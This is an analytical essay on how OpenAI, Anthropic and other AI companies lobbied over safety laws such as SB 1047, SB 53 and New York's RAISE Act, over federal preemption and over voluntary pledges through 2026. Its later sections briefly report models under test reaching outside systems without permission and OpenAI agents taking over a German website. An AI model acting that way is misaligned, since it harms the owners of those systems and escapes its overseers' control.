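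None of the federal bills that OpenAI said it supported would have required the company to do anything. One would have established in law the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models under voluntary agreements. Another would have given researchers access to computing power, and a third would have funded AI education. Like OpenAI, Anthropic thought that regulation should ideally be federal, but it told California's governor that Congress probably would not act in time.

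### The amendments Anthropic sought

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill only if legislators made all the changes it listed. It accepted that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk on their own. But it thought that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that a state agency could force developers to adopt the wrong ones. As an example, it said its own leaders had spent months writing its safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

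Anthropic instead wanted "deterrence", in which each company would write its own protocol and the state would punish dishonesty. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August and said that the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The final text met some of the requests and not others:

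| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency and added a board |
| Limit enforcement before any harm has occurred | Restricted the main fines to actual harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek court orders earlier |
| Consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
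| Let companies choose what their protocols contain | Kept a list of required contents |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove a rule on uniform prices for computing power and models | Adopted |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept the checks |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers and exclude contractors | Kept the broad protection |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Kept 72 hours |

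Anthropic's case for deterrence works for harm that a developer could pay for, such as $500 million of damage. It is much weaker for catastrophes that would cost more than the company owns. Such catastrophes were the main reason for the bill, and enforcement before they occur matters more than compensation afterwards.

Some of the other requests mainly saved companies trouble. The identity checks would have burdened cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, both of which had invested in Anthropic. Anthropic also asked legislators to narrow the protection for whistleblowers because it feared leaks of its intellectual property, a request that was in tension with its emphasis on safety. Legislators had strengthened that protection in June, after reports that OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticise it or risk losing their shares. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google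 said little about whistleblowers in their letters.

On 21 August, the day OpenAI announced its opposition, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic (2024) now believed that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". It expected companies like itself to be able to afford compliance. AI Now Institute calls this waffling, and Amodei never did ask Newsom to sign. Yet Anthropic had promised support only if it got every amendment, and it gave qualified support after getting roughly half. Among the heads of large developers, only Musk, whose company xAI would also have been covered, backed the bill more clearly.

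### The veto

The Senate had approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, asked Newsom to sign it. Polls gave conflicting results. A poll for a sponsor of the bill found that 78% of US voters supported it, while support was 28% in a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, in which respondents were told that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines.

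Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons:

- Covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- The bill applied strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions, and took no account of whether people used it in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.
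- The approach lacked a basis in an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

Newsom's message only partly matched the industry's case. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. His first objection would support a broader law, which no large developer had asked for.

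SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, casts doubt on the first two reasons. Like the earlier bill, it covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how people used them. The third reason fits his later decision better, because he had since convened experts to study the evidence, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. But SB 53 also required far less of developers, so comparing the bills does not show whether the new evidence or the weaker requirements persuaded Newsom to sign.

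Commercial interests certainly had a way to influence the veto. Newsom noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he had warned in May that the state could put itself in a "perilous position" by over-regulating. But a governor might want to protect local jobs and tax revenue even without lobbying. The AI Now Institute attributes the veto to "immense pressure", but some of that pressure came from members of Congress such as Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi. The industry's opposition likely mattered, but Newsom might still have vetoed the bill without it.

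### SB 53 and what "opposed" means

In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047 and based on transparency. The new bill dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, its identity checks on cloud customers, and its Board of Frontier Models. The committee proposed annual independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not include them.

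The law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner when there is imminent danger. Anthropic had requested the 15-day period a year earlier. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million. The law makes a company's published framework binding, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic in February 2026 from dropping its commitment to pause.

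Some of the industry opposed even this bill. The committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Companies can oppose a bill through such groups without signing a letter themselves.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. It still preferred federal rules but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The law required little new of Anthropic, which already published a framework and tested its models. But the endorsement drew political criticism in October, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company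 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

OpenAI's position is harder to classify. On 11 August its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about state rules on frontier models without naming SB 53. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked California to treat developers as "compliant with its state requirements when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework". Signing the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency would count. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to federal testing, so it would have qualified immediately.

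TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 and interpreted the letter as an attempt to discourage Newsom from signing. This is plausible because SB 53 was the state's main bill on frontier models and was only weeks from a final vote. OpenAI could answer that it never asked anyone to reject the bill and only wanted to avoid duplicate work. That answer is fair for the European code, which is stricter than SB 53 in some respects, but much less convincing for a federal agreement, because such agreements were voluntary and did not require companies to publish anything. Lehane also wanted signing a framework to count as compliance, and did not mention whether the company then had to obey it.

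OpenAI's public position was more complicated than outright opposition, because the company sought an exemption that could have removed most of the bill's effect on itself. The final law gave OpenAI part of what it wanted by allowing California to accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents.

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups sponsoring SB 53, said that OpenAI had used a subpoena to intimidate the group while legislators were still debating the bill. OpenAI had issued the subpoena in its lawsuit with Musk, and Calvin said it demanded private messages about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. That explains a request for information about Encode's funding better than it explains a request for messages about SB 53.

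The Senate gave the bill its final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, and it became law on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training, and exempted universities engaged in research.

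Anthropic took no official position at first. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that month that the bill was too broad and could threaten smaller companies, TechCrunch reported. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored it in the state senate, answered that it did not apply to small companies. The bill's $100 million threshold excludes nearly all of them, so the objection was weak. The technology industry spent the following months lobbying Governor Kathy Hochul, who proposed replacing almost all of the bill's text with a version of California's law.

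Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, on condition that the legislature would then amend it. Gounardes and his co-sponsor, Alex Bores, saved the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and won a new office to enforce the law, which the developers themselves would pay for. They also kept a requirement that companies describe their precautions "in detail". They lost the prohibition on risky releases, and the maximum fines fell by 90%. The two states' bills compare as follows:

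| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, as passed in June | RAISE Act, as agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
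| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law in its final form. The changes suited the industry, but Hochul may have had other reasons for making them. Matching California's law makes compliance simpler, and eight days earlier President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The 90% cut to the fine was not needed to make the two laws compatible, though, since a company can comply with both whatever the penalties are.

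### Whether the bills or the binding duties were the problem

Critics of the industry conclude from this record that companies support regulation in general because doing so commits them to nothing, then resist every bill that would bind them. Defenders reply that the bills had real flaws, which people with nothing to gain also noticed. The amendments help to decide between these views, because some fixed flaws and others only reduced what the companies had to do.

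Several changes to SB 1047 fit the defenders' reading. Company officers no longer had to certify uncertain judgments under penalty of perjury. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning protected start-ups that adapt other developers' models. Limiting the shutdown requirement to copies a developer controls made it possible for developers of open models to comply. None of these changes did much to help a large company avoid responsibility for a dangerous model.

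The later changes fit the critics' interpretation better. Concern for open models or university research cannot explain why the largest developers should pay lower fines, go without audits, or have 15 days to report an incident instead of three. The revenue threshold appears to protect small companies, but it also exempts a well-funded developer that spends billions of dollars on training before it has much revenue.

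Dropping the prohibition on risky releases is consistent with both readings, because the prohibition was the part of SB 1047 most likely to deter open models and the only part that could stop any developer from releasing a dangerous product. Legislators could have kept it and written a separate standard for open models, but neither law does so.

If the companies had objected mainly to flaws in the bills, amendments that fixed those flaws should have reduced their opposition. Anthropic did move from conditional refusal to qualified support. But OpenAI came out against SB 1047 after Wiener had fixed much of it, and trade associations continued to oppose both Californian bills. The defenders' reading therefore explains much of the criticism in the summer of 2024, particularly from outside the industry, while the critics' reading better explains OpenAI's record. OpenAI would also have opposed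 SB 1047 if it sincerely believed that regulation should be federal, but that belief would be easier to credit if it had named a federal bill with binding duties that it supported.

| Company | Measure | Position | Requested change or stated objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act | Lobbied for changes in 2022 | Do not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default |
| OpenAI | EU code of practice | Signed | None |
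| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed | Regulate frontier models at federal level |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Disputed; never named the bill in its letter | Count the EU code or a federal agreement as compliance |
| OpenAI | RAISE Act | Supported the final version | None |
| Anthropic | EU code of practice | Signed | None |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Support only if amended, then qualified support | No new regulator, less enforcement before harm, narrower whistleblower protection, 15 days to report |
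| Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed | None, but preferred federal rules |
| Anthropic | RAISE Act | No official position in June, supported the final version | Clark called the June text too broad |
| Meta | EU code of practice | Refused to sign | Legal uncertainty, and measures beyond the Act |
| Meta | SB 1047 | Critical | Obligations on open models, and a lack of testing standards |
| Meta | SB 53 | Lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch | None made public |
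| Google | EU code of practice | Signed with reservations | Risk of slowing AI in Europe |
| Google | SB 1047 | Critical | Harm to California as a place to develop AI |
| xAI | EU code of practice | Signed the safety chapter only | Copyright rules |
| xAI | SB 1047 | Musk supported it | None |
| Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 | Opposed | Punish harmful conduct instead of regulating development |

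## Preemption, postponement and voluntary pledges in place of binding rules

A company can avoid a safety rule without denying the danger. It can ask another level of government to take over the issue (preemption), ask for more time, or offer a voluntary pledge instead. Any of these may be reasonable, though cigarette makers used preemption and voluntary codes to hold off laws on a hazard they knew about. Officials often want the same outcome for their own reasons, so judging a company's influence depends on knowing who asked for what, and when.

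### The ban on state AI laws

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI plan, OpenAI proposed that developers work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" in return for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year (Lehane, 2025). Participating companies would also be shielded from state rules on frontier models, such as SB 1047. Google asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*.

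Two months later House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban covered much more than frontier models and came with no federal AI standard. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) called the ban a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, and quoted a Microsoft executive who warned of "50 conflicting approaches". Most companies left the public argument to trade associations. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta privately urged the Senate to pass the ban, according to a Financial Times report carried in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*.

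Anthropic disagreed with them. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that Dario Amodei, writing in the New York Times, called the motives for the ban "understandable" but the ban itself "far too blunt an instrument".

The Senate's version of the ban used funding to pressure states not to regulate AI. Reuters, carried by Insurance Journal (2025), reported that states regulating AI would lose access only to a new $500 million fund, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the wording threatened $42 billion in broadband grants. Her account on the committee's website, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, and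 then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Senators disliked preemption less than the vote suggests. Cruz had championed the ban but voted to remove it, as MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* noted, and Blackburn objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed its own protections for children. But the vote shows that several of the world's richest companies, with allies in the White House, could not save a measure that state officials in both parties opposed.

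The companies' requests came before the ban and closely matched it, which is fairly good evidence that they influenced it. But officials also had their own reasons to support the ban. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would keep the country ahead of its adversaries, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called it the "correct small government position". Republicans with those views might have written a similar ban without the companies' requests.

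### The case for one national standard

A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a rule in one large state can bind the whole country. S&P Global reports that two members of Congress complained that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator", although people in other states do not elect its legislators. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, and a small company cannot afford a lawyer for each of them. Federal agencies also have classified intelligence that no state can match.

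There is also a safety argument for preemption, which companies seldom make. A state that is home to AI developers gains jobs and tax revenue, while most victims of a catastrophe would live elsewhere, so it has a reason to regulate too lightly. Gavin Newsom's worry about driving companies out of California is an example. A national government has to consider more of the harm because more of the victims would live in its own country.

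The figure of 145 laws overstates the burden on frontier developers, because state AI laws also cover subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination. By mid-2026 OpenAI itself could name only three states with frontier safety legislation, and it described their core requirements as aligned.

The argument for a national standard also depends on Congress adopting one. That standard could be a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not. The 2025 ban amounted to a maximum that allowed states no rules of their own. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes Amodei calling this "the worst of both worlds", since states could not act and there would be "no national policy as a backstop".

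A ban on state AI rules would more likely delay a national law than speed it up, because companies that face no state rules have less reason to help pass a federal one. A bill that set a national standard and overrode state law at the same time would avoid this problem, and the debate would then be about how strict the standard should be.

### The executive order and what followed

In August 2025, after the defeat, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Leading the Future, the pro-AI election network, set up a non-profit called Build American AI to spend at least $10 million on advertisements for federal instead of state regulation. Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* that the non-profit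 does not have to name its donors. Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December.

On 11 December, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot cancel state laws by order, and OpenAI had noted in its submission that preemption would take an act of Congress. The order therefore worked indirectly, directing the Justice Department to sue states, the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws, and agencies to withhold some federal funding, including broadband money.

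Part of the order's purpose seems to have come from the administration rather than the companies, which had mostly complained about cost, confusion and China. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) lists ideological bias among the order's complaints about state laws, and AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* describes a search for laws that make models alter truthful answers.

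The order had produced little by the spring of 2026. On 9 January, Attorney General Pam Bondi created a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline for the list. On 24 April, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, which deals mainly with discrimination. This intervention is the most direct link between one company's wishes and the government's campaign, although Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force.

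Congress moved away from preemption over the year. The White House proposed a national framework early in the year, and in June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have combined federal rules with limits on state ones. By December, none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer.

### OpenAI's reverse federalism

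By June 2026 OpenAI had changed its approach. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) calls the new approach "reverse federalism", in which a few large states pass matching laws. Since developers sell the same models nationwide, these laws act as a national standard, and Congress can later copy them. Lehane wants the laws to require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

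The Illinois legislation includes the audits that SB 53 lacks. Anthropic supported it too, and Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* called it relatively strong. An audit costs far less than a delayed release, but supporting the legislation was still a real change for a company that had asked for relief from state rules on frontier AI fifteen months earlier.

In April, Wired reported that OpenAI backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters such as mass deaths if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Under the bill, a careless developer could have owed the victims nothing, which would have widened the gap between the harm a disaster does and what the company pays for it.

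The most likely reason for the change of approach is that preemption had stalled. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that states were "getting out ahead" of it and that companies were growing impatient. Reverse federalism also limits what states are meant to do. Lehane warns against "policy creep" and says that states should not carry out highly technical reviews or make national security decisions. A state that prohibited unreasonably risky releases, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025, would break the pattern. The approach can therefore hold states to a common maximum by persuasion, although it lets them keep their laws, unlike the 2025 ban.

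### Europe's later deadlines

The European Union kept its AI Act but postponed some of the duties it imposes. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed starting those duties once technical standards were ready, or by a final deadline. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates instead.

| Duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
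| High-risk AI inside products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, including the most capable ones | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Companies had openly asked for a delay. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, called for a pause in June 2025. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but proposed a delay four months later.

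Officials had a practical reason to delay, because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance, and some member states had not chosen a regulator. Sweden's prime minister also wanted a pause, as did Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda. But the standards were already behind schedule when the Commission refused a pause in July. That it reversed itself without much new information is one of the better signs that pressure mattered, though the pressure came from governments as well as companies.

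The delay has little to do with catastrophic risk, because most of the postponed duties concern unfair or faulty decisions about individuals. The rules for the most capable models, which cover risks such as large cyberattacks and loss of control, were not delayed.

### The promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models with outside help for dangerous capabilities before release, protect unreleased models from theft, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

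In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored companies on whether they had kept their commitments. They broke each commitment into specific actions and gave points for those they could confirm from public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only slightly above half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

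These scores measure disclosure, and the companies' conduct may have been better or worse. A company might guard its models well and sensibly refuse to explain how, or it might publish a thorough-looking report on a hurried test. OpenAI's high score is compatible with the Financial Times report that it had cut testing from months to days. The zeros still show that a pledge requiring no proof is weak, because after two years an outsider could not tell whether most of the companies had kept it.

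The Biden administration treated the pledges as a stopgap rather than a replacement for law. Under their terms, they would last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The pledges outlasted that binding rule, mostly because Trump disliked it and rescinded it in January 2025.

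### The White House accord of September 2026

AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) reported on 15 September that three heads of leading developers, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wanted greater government oversight. It also reported that Trump had dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump wants agencies to use for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

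The accord describes four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
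4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible way to organise a safety department. A company would find it harder to withhold information from a board committee that hears directly from an auditor, and could face lawsuits from customers or investors if it falsely claimed to have such an auditor. However, NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

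The accord creates no new legal requirement, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, and Trump called it only "morally binding". It has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also sets no deadline and no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

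Amodei's essay of 12 September had asked for a good deal more:

| Amodei's proposal | The accord |
|---|---|
| Evaluators with the access that employees have, free to publish unwelcome findings | An outside auditor, with no stated level of access or right to publish |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Regular meetings about standards, with no limit on progress |
| Agreements with authoritarian governments | Nothing |

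Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Signing required very little of the companies. It didn't commit them to oppose a law, since the text acknowledges that legislators might later make the steps compulsory.

The evidence ties the accord's weakness more closely to the administration than to OpenAI or Anthropic. Semafor reported that Altman took a plan that included mandatory review of models to Congress in June, a day after Trump signed an order that only suggested a 30-day review before release. The administration had still not published the rules for that review by 9 September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to ask for them (ARI, 2026). In mid-September Sacks told companies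 to regulate themselves and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

Commercial interests could still influence policy through Trump's advisers. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reports that Sacks and Huang advised Trump, and Huang's company sells more chips when developers build faster. But Trump also believed that AI was driving economic growth and that the country had to beat China, and either belief could have led him to the same policy without Huang's advice.

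### The Senate bill blocked the same day

While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made safety reviews compulsory. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

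Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that Congress should not legislate hastily. He was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on his own bill on catastrophic risk. Warner had told Reuters, for its article *'I'm not a doomer'*, that much of that bill dealt with reporting incidents after they happened.

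One objection does not show what a majority of senators wanted. This was the second objection that month. On 16 September, Rand Paul had blocked a bill by his fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that checks prescriptions, and offered a study committee instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

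Cruz's objection can be explained without a company's request. He had favoured preemption and light regulation for two years, and two of the largest developers were publicly asking for more oversight at the time. But he also said that any federal standard must deal with the "patchwork of state laws", as the industry had demanded since early 2025. Tying a federal standard to limits on state laws makes it harder to pass, because many of the votes for strict standards would have to come from legislators who want states to remain free to go further.

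### The Paris Call

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so the call does little to reassure a developer that its closest rivals will be equally careful. In 2023 France's government had already preferred codes of conduct to binding European rules, while Mistral was also lobbying for lighter rules.

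## The 2026 calls for binding rules, and whether they serve the companies' interests

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic supported laws that mostly required them to publish their safety plans and report accidents. In 2026 both companies asked for mandatory outside tests for all frontier developers, and Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to stop a release. Sceptics suspect that these rules would protect the companies' business as much as the public.

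### How the companies changed position

Anthropic published its proposal in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that the company had backed disclosure laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and an early law might have demanded useless paperwork. He thought the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had ended that uncertainty, and that the government should now treat frontier models like aircraft. Independent testers would examine each model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable.

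OpenAI also had a federal plan by June. The Institute for Security and Technology commented on it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), warning that the plan's testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI, the small federal agency that evaluates AI models. The institute also noted that OpenAI had reduced its treatment of liability for severe harm to a single principle, although liability would give the plan's other duties consequences.

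In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems without permission, and Meta reported something similar. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose its incident. On 21 August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, and strengthen the law's cybersecurity requirements. A year earlier the company had sought a way to be exempt from the state's rules.

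On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote for OpenAI that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned in December, and endorsed four Californian bills:

- SB 813 creates a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors.
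- SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864 makes companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards.

OpenAI admitted that it had not supported some of these bills before, and said a recent jump in AI capabilities had made it reconsider. But the legislature had already passed all four when OpenAI endorsed them. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, so OpenAI's support can have done little to get those two into law.

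### What they asked for and what they already did

| Request | Made by | What the company already did |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of frontier models | Both | Used outside testers by choice |
| Government power to block a release | Anthropic | Obeyed federal orders to restrict its models in June |
| Monitoring during training and testing | OpenAI | Monitored everything its Astra model did, including its written reasoning |
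| Prompt notice to organisations whose systems a model breaks into | OpenAI | Disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but kept quiet about another incident for weeks |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Anthropic | Waited 14 days |

Anthropic's waiting period comes from an outline for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. It would require considerably more of Anthropic than the company does now, while OpenAI's requests are closer to what it already does. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that a well-resourced developer already does everything on OpenAI's list.

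This is mostly fair, but the duty to notify victims is an exception. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring, and that company officials had known for weeks without making it public. In August OpenAI asked for a rule about models that bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which might not cover an agent that takes over a website that holds no confidential information. The September version also covers altering or destroying protected systems, and it requires the developer to tell the victim, though not the public.

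A law that requires what a company already does still has some value, because companies can abandon voluntary practices, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Companies still have an incentive to do this. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*.

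### Four explanations

The companies say the evidence changed. Others suggest less flattering reasons, and each explanation predicts something different about what the companies would ask for and when.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The incidents changed minds | The requests follow the incidents, address what went wrong, and survive when they become expensive |
| The rules would be a regulatory moat | The companies favour fixed costs that also fall on smaller rivals, and resist rules that delay the leaders |
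| A law is coming anyway | The companies move after lawmakers do, offer their own text, and seek limits on regulators or states in return |
| Voters wanted action before an election | The requests are public and general, and fade after the vote on 3 November |

OpenAI's August request fits the incidents closely, since it asked California to close the gap they had exposed. But the broader change started too early for the incidents to explain it. Both companies had proposed federal testing in June, before the July disclosures, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a remarkable shift in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and what it could do to computer security. The incidents probably made OpenAI's requests more specific and more urgent.

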